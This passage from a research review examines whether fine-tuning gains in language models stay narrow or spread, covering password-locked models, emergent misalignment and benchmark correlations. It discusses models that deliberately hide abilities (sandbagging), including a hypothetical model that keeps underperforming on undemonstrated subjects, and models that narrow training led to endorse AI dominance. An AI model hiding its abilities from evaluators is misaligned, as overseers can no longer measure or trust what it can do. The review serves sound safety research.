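The experiment also allows a rough comparison between a hidden skill and a missing one. Before Greenblatt and colleagues used Pythia-1B as the weak model for MATH, they fine-tuned it on good answers to about 1,250 problems, a tenth of the total, so that it would at least attempt them. It remained so bad at mathematics that the locked model imitating it solved only about 3%. A few demonstrations largely restored the locked model's hidden skill, whereas over a thousand had left Pythia-1B failing at almost everything. The contrast is very large, though the two models also differ in size and earlier training, so this isn't a clean control.

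The results on ordinary models in earlier sections fit this account. Training on thousands of Django examples improved performance on the Django task but did little for neighbouring tasks, and only training on logic problems produced a large gain in logic. If those models had a hidden general skill that a single change could unlock, any of the training sets might have unlocked it.

The planted locks may also have been shallow. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's answers, which should have taught them nothing useful. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, probably because any further training disturbed the lock. The rise was small compared with the gains from good demonstrations, so this effect can explain only a little of the main result.

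Greenblatt and colleagues tested a deeper lock by training networks of 18 million parameters from scratch on a toy task. Each problem gave four digits and a list of functions to apply to them in turn. The networks learned to skip half of the 32 possible functions unless they were given the password. Networks that learned this lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover as networks that learned the functions first and the lock later. They still recovered eventually, with a fairly small number of demonstrations.

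This makes it less likely that quick recovery results only from adding the lock late in training. But the toy experiment measured how many demonstrations recovery takes, not whether demonstrations of some functions restore the others. Every network had also been trained on correct answers for all 32 functions, so none lacked a skill.

### How far planted locks resemble ordinary models

*Narrow finetuning is different* makes a broader objection to training a model on one narrow kind of data and then drawing conclusions about ordinary models. It says that what a model learns this way is probably more fragile than what it learns from pre-training or from fine-tuning on a varied mixture, and gives the password-locked models as an example. If the lock is fragile, it will be too easy to remove, and the experiments will exaggerate how much a few demonstrations can do.

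One of the researchers behind the password-locked models agreed in a comment on the post. His best guess was that their results underestimate the training data needed by a factor of two to ten, but not by more than a hundred. He based this on the toy task and was not very confident in the range. The result would still be striking if it took ten demonstrations to get the effect that one had in the experiment.

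One of the post's authors had also fine-tuned models to believe false facts and noticed that the models sometimes mentioned these facts in only loosely related conversations. New models trained on the same kind of documents mixed with generic text still believed the false fact, but it seemed less prominent. Some of the wide effects of narrow training may therefore occur because the training data contains only narrow material. That would fit the results on mixed training data, where added variety reduced unwanted changes on other tasks.

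The post also gives two reasons not to dismiss such experiments. Some users fine-tune commercial models on narrow data, so the experiments apply to them directly, and the later training of leading models is much narrower than pre-training. A commenter argued that every training method except pre-training on web text is narrow. Another replied that narrowness is a matter of degree, and that researchers' training sets are narrower still.

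Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They trained their locked models directly on good answers to the task, so those answers may be unusually easy to bring out. An ability hidden for natural reasons might depend on context in more complicated ways than whether a password is present, and the model might never have practised using it. They also trained the weak model on good answers, which gave reinforcement learning some correct attempts to reward. A real case might not provide any.

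In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt say they think their results on the spread from one subject to another may be too optimistic. Nobody in the experiments controlled how the locks would respond to training on new data, whereas a model that was deliberately hiding its abilities might start answering well on the subject of the demonstrations and continue to answer badly on others. They also consider password-locked models a poor stand-in for models that fail to show an ability by accident. Even so, they take the results as evidence that recovery is fairly easy when good answers are salient to the model, meaning already prominent among the things it might produce.

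GPT-4o-mini can say whether a tweet is positive or negative, but it doesn't do so when told only to evaluate the text. In a small test, fine-tuning on 256 labelled tweets brought this ability out, and the gain carried over to French, even when the labels were as arbitrary as "horizontal" for positive and "vertical" for negative. But when asked for the opposite of their evaluation, only models trained with a sensible pair of labels, such as "positive" and "negative", ever managed it. How far the gain spread therefore depended on the form of the training examples. The test shows that fine-tuning can elicit an ability that the model already had and that nobody had deliberately hidden.

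### The spread of bad behaviour

Narrow training can also have wide effects on how a model behaves. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). After fine-tuning only on insecure code, a model also endorsed AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. The model could already write such things, and the training made it more likely to do so, which is a change in disposition rather than skill.

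Askin and colleagues tested how far this kind of change spreads across three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising). They fine-tuned models on 4,100 harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations of subject and task, then tested them on all 12. A second model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent and either harmful or misleading.

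The bad behaviour usually spread well to other subjects but less well to other tasks. The training task also had a large effect on how often it appeared. Averaged over all 12 combinations, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 62.7% of the time after training on bad tutoring and 24.2% after training on bad summaries. The training subject made little difference, with averages between 45.5% and 47.9%.

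One exception came from a related experiment, in which a Qwen model learned from another model that had trained on bad medical tutoring. It gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of requests for medical advice and 45.2% of requests for finance tutoring, so the behaviour spread further to a new task than to a new subject. Advice and tutoring are similar, since in both the model can tell the user what to do. Some requests also leave more room for a harmful answer, so differences between the test tasks partly reflect the requests themselves.

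Askin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each prompt described a sequence of steps, and each task had two answers, one of which they arbitrarily called misaligned. They trained the model to give the first answer everywhere, then trained it to give the second on one task in one domain, using ten updates of 16 examples each. The table shows how much more often the model then gave the second answer across five domains.

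| Task | First answer | Second answer ("misaligned") | Rise in second answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task | First step that occurs once | First step that occurs more than once | 84 to 93 |
| Frequency | Most frequent step | Least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| Position | Last step | First step | 28 to 39 |
| Ends or middle | First and last steps | Middle step | 11 to 21 |
| Majority | Step that makes up over half the sequence | A different step | About 0 |

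On the trained task, the change was nearly as large in a domain that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. On other tasks, it ranged from large to none. Askin and colleagues suggest that the behaviour spread most to tasks that also select steps by position or count. But the majority task, which they say also requires counting, showed no change. They also proposed the explanation after the results, which weakens it further.

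Good behaviour spread more easily than bad. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned models on good answers, most of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. They suggest that a similar asymmetry in their other experiments may come from the extensive safety training these models had already received. If so, the result resembles removing a password lock, since a narrow set of examples had a wide effect by restoring behaviour the model had already learned.

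The artificial language also let them vary the pre-training data. On the hardest task, raising the share of second ("misaligned") answers in that data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled their later spread to other tasks and domains, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. Even the lowest share was nearly a third, so all of these models had already learned to give the "misaligned" answer before the narrow training began.

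## Theories of why gains stay narrow or spread, and measurements inside models

The password-lock experiments suggest that the effects of training spread widely when training only changes which existing behaviours a model uses. Some theories make this idea precise, and researchers have looked inside fine-tuned models to see what training changed.

### Reweighting the base model's answers

The simplest theory concerns the penalised RL described in the first section. For a given prompt, this kind of training looks for the probabilities q that maximise

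(average reward) − β × KL(q, p₀)

As before, p₀ stands for the base model's probabilities and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p₀. The best possible q gives an answer y the probability

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where R(y) is the answer's reward. Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The earlier formula for the odds between two answers follows from this one, because Z cancels.

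Suppose the base model gives the right answer 2% of the time and a wrong one 98% of the time, and the rewards are 1 and 0. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Factor for the right answer, exp(1/β) | Probability of the right answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.8% |

The right answer becomes the more likely one when the factor passes 49, at a β of about 0.26. Li and Liu note that behaviour can therefore seem to change suddenly when the penalty or the difference in reward crosses a threshold.

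Answers that earn the same reward keep their original probabilities relative to one another. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the answers with the highest reward.

The formula describes the best possible result, which training may never reach. If a right answer has a base probability of one in a trillion, the formula with β at 0.02 makes it almost certain, because exp(50) is far greater than a trillion. In practice, the model has to write the answer before a grader can reward it, which would take about 60 billion rounds on average at 16 attempts per round.

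Li and Liu fit supervised fine-tuning into the same formula by solving for the reward that would have produced the demonstrations' probabilities. That reward is β times the logarithm of p_demo(y) / p₀(y), where p_demo is an answer's probability among the demonstrations. This describes fine-tuning more than it explains it, because such a reward exists for any demonstrations to which the base model gives nonzero probability. As an answer's base probability approaches zero, the required reward grows without limit, and Li and Liu treat this as the boundary between elicitation and creation.

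### What a model can practically reach

That boundary is of little use in practice, which is why Li and Liu work with accessible support, the behaviours within a model's reach on a finite budget. They divide the effects of fine-tuning into four regimes:

| Regime | What the base model does | What it takes to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already behaves as wanted in many attempts | Demonstrations or rewards that make the behaviour steadier |
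| Tail reweighting | Succeeds rarely, but often enough to show up in repeated attempts | A grader that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Almost never gets through a series of unlikely steps | Search, grading of intermediate steps, or tools |
| Unsupported | Never produces the behaviour, and the training data has no examples of it | New information or a different learning process |

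Training a model to follow a format or adopt a style often falls in the first regime. The 2% example above falls in the second, where scores can jump even though the model learns nothing new.

An invented example shows how the third differs. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. The chance of a complete proof is 0.3²⁰, or about one in 30 billion, so ordinary sampling will almost never produce one for a grader to reward. If a program checks each step and lets the model retry until it succeeds, the whole proof takes an average of about 67 attempts at individual steps. RL on the resulting proofs could then teach the model something it couldn't practically do before, but much of the gain would come from the step-by-step checking.

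Demonstrations from a stronger model can also get a model past such a barrier. For example, the small OLMo model could solve almost no grid puzzles, so it had to imitate a stronger model's solutions before RL had much to reward. Li and Liu therefore object to comparing RL with SFT on ordinary demonstrations. RL selects the model's rare successes, so a fairer comparison would use SFT on answers that a grader had also selected.

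This scheme's weakness is that a behaviour's regime depends on the sampling budget. With a hundred billion attempts, the 20-step proof would move from the third regime to the second. Experimenters also cannot easily show that a behaviour is out of reach. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below one in a million, they would need to see it fail about three million times in a row on the same problem.

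Cheng and colleagues took 1,024 samples per problem at top-p 0.95, a common setting that drops the least likely options at each word. This rules out some answers that the model could write under other settings, however many samples are taken. Gemma's jump from no successes to 749 on one box-moving puzzle could therefore belong to either the second or the third regime.

Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique estimator and depends on the base model, sampling method, grader and compute budget. Their position paper contains no experiments. The regimes are a good reminder that a higher score can come about in different ways, but they are hard to test and don't predict whether a gain on one task will transfer to another. The reweighting formula doesn't predict this either, because it treats every prompt separately.

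### When a preference carries over to a new task

Cheng and colleagues use a simplified model in which training on one prompt can affect answers to others. In it, a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list, then uses it to write an answer. On a mathematics problem, the strategies might be to set up equations, look for a pattern in small cases, or search through every possibility. RL makes the language model pick successful strategies more often on the training problems. This preference carries over to a new problem to the extent that the language model represents the new problem and the training problems similarly.

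In the theory, φ(x) is a list of numbers, called features, that represents the prompt x. The overlap between a new prompt x′ and a training prompt xᵢ is

c(x′, xᵢ) = [φ(x′) · φ(xᵢ)] / [φ(xᵢ) · φ(xᵢ)]

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The overlap is 1 if the two prompts have identical features and 0 if they have nothing in common. For each strategy z, let T(z) be the sum of the new prompt's overlaps with every training problem on which z is valid. If valid strategies earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, Cheng and colleagues' transfer rule and the reweighting formula together give

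q(z) = p₀(z) × exp(T(z) / β) / Z

for the probability of choosing z on the new prompt. This has the same form as before, but T(z) takes the place of the reward. The model acts as if each strategy had earned a reward on the new task, though the credit comes entirely from other problems.

Cheng and colleagues' theorem covers the limit in which β approaches zero. Only the strategies with the highest total survive, and they keep their original proportions. Call this surviving set S, and let M be the set of strategies that are valid on the new task. The probability of choosing a valid strategy becomes

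p₀(strategies in both S and M) / p₀(strategies in S)

Suppose the base model chooses strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3, and that training favours A and B equally, so S contains those two. The effect on a new task depends on which strategies are valid there:

| Valid on the new task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 |
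| A and B | 0.70 | 0.7 / 0.7 = 1.00 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 / 0.7 = 0 |

The same training can therefore raise success on one task from 0.50 to 0.71 and lower it on another from 0.50 to 0.29. In both cases the model has only changed how often it uses the strategies it already had, without learning or losing any.

The theorem for SFT is similar, except that only strategies that appear in the demonstrations receive credit. If every demonstration uses B, the model keeps only B, even if A would also have solved every training problem. Success on a task that requires A then falls from 0.50 to zero, whereas RL would have raised it. Success on a task that requires B rises from 0.20 to 1, compared with 0.29 after RL. On this account, the effect of SFT depends largely on whose solutions the model imitates. That would fit the wider losses of Gemma, which imitated a Qwen model.

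The password-locked models also fit the theory, although Cheng and colleagues don't discuss them. Such a model has roughly two strategies, answering as well as it can and imitating a weak model. Good demonstrations in one subject favour the first strategy, which is also the right one in the other subjects.

### How far to trust the theorem

The theorem is exact only for a system much simpler than a language model, in which training leaves the features fixed and no two training prompts overlap. Cheng and colleagues write that their analysis extends to linearly independent features, meaning that no prompt's features are a weighted sum of the others'. That would still require at least 48,000 features for their 48,000 mathematics problems, while a model of this size represents each word with only a few thousand numbers.

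The success figures in the table above also assume that the model always succeeds if it picks a valid strategy. A second version of the result instead uses the base model's success rate with each strategy, but it assumes that training does not change how well the model carries out strategies on the new task. Neither version covers a model that gets better at arithmetic on one task and then makes fewer mistakes on another, which is one of the main things people mean by a stronger underlying capability.

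The all-or-nothing results come from taking β to zero. Suppose the new prompt has an overlap of 0.6 with a training problem on which A and B both work, and 0.1 with another on which only A works. A's total is then 0.7 and B's is 0.6, so in the limit B's probability falls to zero, no matter how small A's lead is. With β at 0.5, the change is much milder, and the probabilities would be 0.68 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.10 for C. The theorem also needs some penalty, however small. Cheng and colleagues note that without one, the model would keep only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

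The theorem also cannot show whether RL ever creates abilities, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies. It does show that a model can solve more problems in many attempts without any new strategy. For example, if the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the rate to one in 200, that chance becomes 99%, while Pass@1 on the problem rises by less than half a percentage point.

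The theory implies that RL should concentrate a model on fewer strategies. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that the RL model used an average of about 0.6 fewer solution methods per question than the base model. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). On one programming question, eight of the base model's answers used binary search on a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the RL model's answers used binary search.

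The RL model also used some methods that were absent from the base model's samples. On another programming question, all 16 base answers compared positions directly, while 11 of the RL model's 16 used binary search. This is still compatible with reweighting, because the base model could have used binary search too rarely for it to appear in 16 samples, and RL could have made it more common.

The mix of methods changed along with the scores, but these counts don't establish that the change in methods caused the gains or losses. The counts also include methods that don't work, because the language model labelled the answers without checking correctness.

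More seriously, Cheng and colleagues did not work out S, M or the overlaps for any real task before testing a model on it. They describe their results as compatible with the theory, but almost any pattern would be, because we can explain a gain by supposing that training favoured a valid strategy and a loss by supposing the opposite. A proper test would first identify the strategies on both tasks, then predict which scores will fall.

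Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps of training, then trained for another 150 steps to see whether the curves still held. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. Over those first 200 steps, each doubling of computing time spent on mathematics added about 3.9 points on AIME 2024, 3.2 on the planning test ACPBench and 0.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Their theoretical justification for such curves assumes that transfer is positive, so it can't explain why some scores fall.

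### Wrappers around old abilities

Measurements inside a model can show whether its old abilities remain in place after fine-tuning. The strongest evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers alter part of the network and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Other measurements only show that an internal difference accompanies a difference in scores.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues carried out an early set of interventions on small models with known abilities. In one version of the symbol-counting experiment from the first section, 99.9% of the counting tasks in pre-training were about the symbol *a* and 0.1% were about *b*. Every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The fine-tuned model did well only on strings with this pattern, as it would if it counted *a* and added one.

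When Jain and colleagues removed between 5 and 15 well-chosen neurons, the model went back to counting *a*, and its accuracy at counting *b* fell. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned skill was a thin wrapper over the old ability, at least after training with a low learning rate. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the number of *a*s from the model's internal signals. The probe often succeeded, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

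The model learned to count *b* properly if *b* had been common enough in pre-training, even when most of the fine-tuning data allowed the shortcut. Fine-tuning may therefore produce a gain that spreads when the base model already has a useful ability, and otherwise teach it a trick that fits only the training examples.

Further training can remove a wrapper. Jain and colleagues retrained the models to count *a* and compared them with a model that had learned to count *b* from the start. Models that had counted *b* often in pre-training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had relied on the shortcut had a much smaller head start, taking about 3,000 steps against about 4,500 for the comparison model.

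They repeated the test on small models that write children's stories. Fine-tuning discouraged the models from including plot twists, and further training on stories with twists brought them back. After 300 steps of this further training, the six fine-tuned models included a twist in 50% to 81% of their stories, compared with 44% for a control model that had never seen stories with twists before this training.

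Part of that difference existed before the further training began, when four of the six still included twists in 31% to 69% of their stories. The other two started at 12%, the same as the control, and reached 69% and 81% after 300 steps. Nearly all of the published percentages are rounded sixteenths, so each may come from only 16 stories. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, is stronger evidence. It fell quickly in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the comparison models.

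If fine-tuning usually works this way, it explains why a gain can be narrow and why an ability that seems lost can return quickly. But Jain and colleagues designed the counting task to offer a shortcut, and their models were tiny even for 2023. In one of their experiments, a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut changed the underlying computation. So fine-tuning can produce wrappers, but we can't assume that it always does.

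### How far a model moves in training

Huan and colleagues measured how much training on mathematics changed their models' internal signals on questions unrelated to that training. At each layer, they reduced the signals to two main directions of variation and found the average position along each. They then averaged these positions over the layers and measured the distance between the base model's result and the fine-tuned model's.

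| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT, demonstrations written in thinking mode | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT, demonstrations written without it | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

Huan and colleagues also found that RL changed the models' next-word probabilities less than SFT did. On mathematics, RL mostly affected words that structure an argument, such as "But" and "So", while SFT affected many words irrelevant to the task. They conclude that RL protects other abilities because it disturbs the model less.

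Their figures support this only in part, because the distance a model moves is evidently a poor guide to whether it gets worse. On non-reasoning tasks, RL and SFT in thinking mode moved the model almost equally far, 36.9 and 38.2, yet RL raised all four scores and SFT lowered all four. SFT without thinking mode moved it three times as far but did less damage, with an average score of 29.0% compared with 21.1% for SFT with thinking mode. RL also moved the model further on non-reasoning tasks than on mathematics, and performance still improved.

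This comparison is correlational, and the higher learning rate used for SFT could have caused both the larger internal shifts and the forgetting. An experimenter could test whether the shifts cause the forgetting by reversing them on some inputs and checking whether the lost performance returns.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that SFT and RL altered a similar share of a model's parameters but had different effects on its skills. This is another reason to doubt that the amount of change is what matters. The paper's benchmark separates reasoning into calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and detecting errors. For instance, solving a problem about a block on a spring requires recalling a law of energy, following the motion, calculating a speed and checking the units.

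The RL models stayed fairly balanced across these skills. SFT tended to strengthen one or two, often calculation or error detection, while others, such as simulation and listing cases, fell below the base model's level. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. That's possible, but the comparison doesn't rule out the size of the parameter changes as the cause, because two methods can alter the same share of parameters by very different amounts.

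### Whether shared components help or harm

Training on one task might be expected to help another that relies on the same parts of a network, but Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for tasks of different kinds in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering or translation, using two datasets for each task.

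The researchers treated each network as a set of components joined by connections to find the parts that matter for a task. They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if one connection carried the signal from a damaged input, such as a film review with its emotional words masked. For each task, they kept the 400 connections with the largest estimated effects.

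Because these are estimates, Li and colleagues checked them by replacing the signals on the top 400 connections, which cut performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random connections cut it by 44% to 67%. The selected connections matter more, but the drop from random ones shows that the task also depends on other connections.

The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most. A layer can therefore change a great deal without being important to the task, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the size of an internal shift.

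Li and colleagues then looked at 24 combinations of a training dataset and a test dataset from different kinds of task. Training usually made the model worse on the test dataset. They report that in all four models, performance fell further when the two tasks shared a larger number of important components.

Li and colleagues' table gives much weaker support for this. If we treat every change listed for these pairs as a loss, the correlation between overlap and loss is 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.06 for GPT-2 Small and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. They report 0.5 for GPT-2. With 24 pairs, only the Qwen2 correlation is clearly distinguishable from zero, and treating the pairs as independent overstates even that certainty, because each fine-tuned model appears in four of them.

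Some of the losses may also come from a change in the form of the answers. After training on sentiment labels, Llama-3.2-1B lost 99% of its score on one translation dataset, probably because it gave labels instead of translations. Similarly, the Django models trained on completion failed when asked for whole methods.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the shared components cause the losses. They froze the components that two tasks had in common, fine-tuned the rest of the network on the first task, and tested it on the second. In all nine cases, across two small models, performance on the second task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

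This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but they report no comparison with freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components. Freezing any large part of a network limits how much training can change it, so doing this would probably also reduce forgetting. The published results for this test also give only the scores on the second task, so the frozen models may have forgotten less simply because they learned less of the first.

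Cheng and colleagues' theory may reconcile these findings with the view that gains spread through shared components, although the two seem to conflict. In the theory, overlap determines how strongly a preference carries over to a new task. More overlap can therefore produce a larger gain if the preferred strategy works on that task, or a larger loss if it doesn't.

Li and colleagues' results for similar tasks fit this fairly well. When they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another of the same kind, such as two sets of reviews, the score rose in 23 of 24 cases. The average overlap was about 36%, slightly more than the 30% for dissimilar tasks, where scores usually fell. Overlap alone therefore didn't determine whether scores rose or fell.

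Sharing more important connections didn't reliably lead to larger changes in score, although the theory suggests it should. Training Llama-2-7B on film reviews improved its score on business reviews by 89%, though the two tasks shared only 8% of their important connections. Training it on business reviews changed its score on a question-answering dataset by only 0.6%, though those tasks shared 44.5%.

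The two kinds of overlap may be too different to compare. Cheng and colleagues mean the similarity between a model's representations of two prompts, which they did not measure, while Li and colleagues counted shared connections. Two tasks can use the same connection for different purposes. For example, a component that picks out emotional words can help the model classify a review but also affect how it translates the review. Counting shared connections therefore can't show whether two tasks need the same skill or use the same part of the network in incompatible ways.

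## Evidence from released models and their benchmark scores

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fine-tuned models specifically for the experiment. Released models are closer to what people use, and there are enough of them to look for patterns in their scores. But they differ in size, base model, training data and training method at once, and developers often keep the data secret. If a new model beats an older one at both programming and mathematics, a gain in one may have carried over to the other, or the developer may have trained the model on both.

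### An audit of reasoning models

Comparing each fine-tuned model with its own base model removes some of these differences. Alongside their controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models. They conclude that most models that improved at mathematics did not transfer the gain to other domains. They also found that the training method predicted transfer better than a model's size or family did.

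The paper's first conclusion is too broad for its figures. It lists transfer indices for 15 models, and 14 are positive for other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams). The non-reasoning tests were the only category in which most models, ten of the 15, had a negative index.

The science scores don't favour RL either. All nine SFT models improved on GPQA-Diamond, by an average of 21 points, while the six RL models gained an average of 3 points and two of them got worse. These gains aren't necessarily transfer, because some models were trained on more than mathematics. The two General-Reasoner models, for example, were also trained on subjects such as chemistry and business.

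The SFT models did much worse on the non-reasoning tests, but they also tended to start from higher scores. Seven of the nine started from models that already had instruction training, while all six RL models started from models listed without it. On the instruction-following test IFEval, all eight of the 15 models that started above 75% got worse, including one RL model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, which fell from 83.8% to 59.8%. Of the seven that started below 70%, five improved. Starting score therefore predicts whether a model's IFEval score rose or fell in 13 of the 15 cases, and training method predicts it in 12.

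The two General-Reasoner models allow a fairer comparison, because they share a base model and a set of training questions. These are their average scores in each group of four tests:

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After SFT | 41.7 | 42.0 | 23.3 |
| After RL | 40.0 | 52.0 | 45.9 |

The two models gained about equally in mathematics, so a larger gain there can't explain why only the SFT model got worse on the non-reasoning tests. Much of the gain in other reasoning again comes from the planning test, ACPBench. Without that test, the RL model gained 7.7 points and the SFT model lost 2.1. This comparison is better evidence for RL than the rest of the audit, but it covers only one pair of models, and the SFT model's 10.8% on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions again looks like a format failure.

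There is even less evidence about model size and family. In two pairs of SFT models, each pairing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one, the larger model lost less on non-reasoning tests. The audit compares families in only one pair, a Llama model with a non-reasoning index of 76.1 and a Qwen model with 11.4. The Llama figure depends on a rise from 0.2% to 0.7% on CoQA, which counts as a relative gain of 250%. The model with the highest non-reasoning index, 104.5, gained one point on each of two tests that it almost always fails and got slightly worse on the other two.

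### Why scores on different tests rise together

A released model that does well on one test usually does well on others, whereas we might expect narrow gains to leave each model good at only the few tests its developer cared about. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

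Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation even if the benchmarks rank current models differently.

Researchers can summarise such scores with principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and usually put all the columns on the same scale. The method then finds a weight for each test that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. These totals are the first component, or common factor. Each later component does the same with the variation that earlier components leave.

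If every pair of k tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component explains this share of the variation:

[1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

For ten tests, that is 10% if the tests are unrelated, 55% if r is 0.5, and 91% if r is 0.9.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the scores behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single number. The first component explains about half the variation. All the main weights are positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

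Epoch AI compared the other components with components from random data of the same shape to see which might be real. All were no larger than noise would produce except the second, which was borderline. It has positive weights on tests of operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

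The exact shares are uncertain because many models have no scores on many of the tests. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which could make the tests look more closely related than they are. The choice of tests also matters. The *ADELE technical blog* on AI evaluation argues that this kind of analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities. It cites two earlier studies of language models that reached conflicting results, one finding three factors and the other only one.

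Even a very strong common factor wouldn't show that training on one task improves the others. Suppose several companies train models in programming, mathematics and translation, and every million dollars spent on a subject adds one point in that subject alone. If each company divides its budget equally, the companies with larger budgets will have higher scores in all three subjects, and a single factor will explain all the variation, even though spending more on programming would not raise mathematics scores.

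Something similar seems to happen in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities. But in the research Gobet and Sala pooled, practising one mental task did not improve performance on distant ones. So abilities can share a common factor across people even when practice on one task does little or nothing for a person's performance on distant tasks.

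Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs an AI's performance on everything, from a "contingent" world, in which developers work on each ability separately. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. This reading is plausible, but the component is barely distinguishable from noise.

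### Giving every model the same practice

Models also differ in how much they have been trained on the kind of task in a benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025; first released in 2024) calls this "training on the test task". It is different from leaking the test questions. A model pre-trained on thousands of multiple-choice science questions would have an advantage on a benchmark of such questions over a model that had rarely seen any, even if none of the benchmark's own questions were in the training data.

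Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that one family of models may seem better than another because it has had more training on data relevant to the test. To correct for this, they fine-tune every model on the same relevant data before testing it. They found that most cases of "emergence", in which an ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models, disappeared after this fine-tuning.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark on up to 50,000 examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the benchmarks' rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

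Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked on average 76% of model pairs in the same order before the practice and 88% after it. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. After the practice, the first component explained 86% of the variation in scores.

This suggests some of the differences in direct test scores came from narrow preparation. If preparation for one mathematics test had helped equally with the other, the two tests should have agreed better from the start. The base model's general quality seems to have mattered more in the end. Among models without instruction training, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before the practice also tended to score higher after it.

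The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so size alone could produce a strong common factor. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning had unusual effects, for example where it failed to help more than a fifth of the models. They tested each model on the same benchmark they had fine-tuned it on, so the experiment doesn't measure whether fine-tuning on one benchmark raises scores on another.

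Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the same idea to reasoning models. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The published scores of the fine-tuned versions were an average of 27 points higher.

Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same two stages of RL. The first used a single problem with its answer, mostly to teach the format. The second used the benchmark's own questions without the answers, and rewarded a model when its answer matched the one it produced most often across repeated attempts. Afterwards, the average gap almost disappeared, and the original model beat several of the fine-tuned ones.

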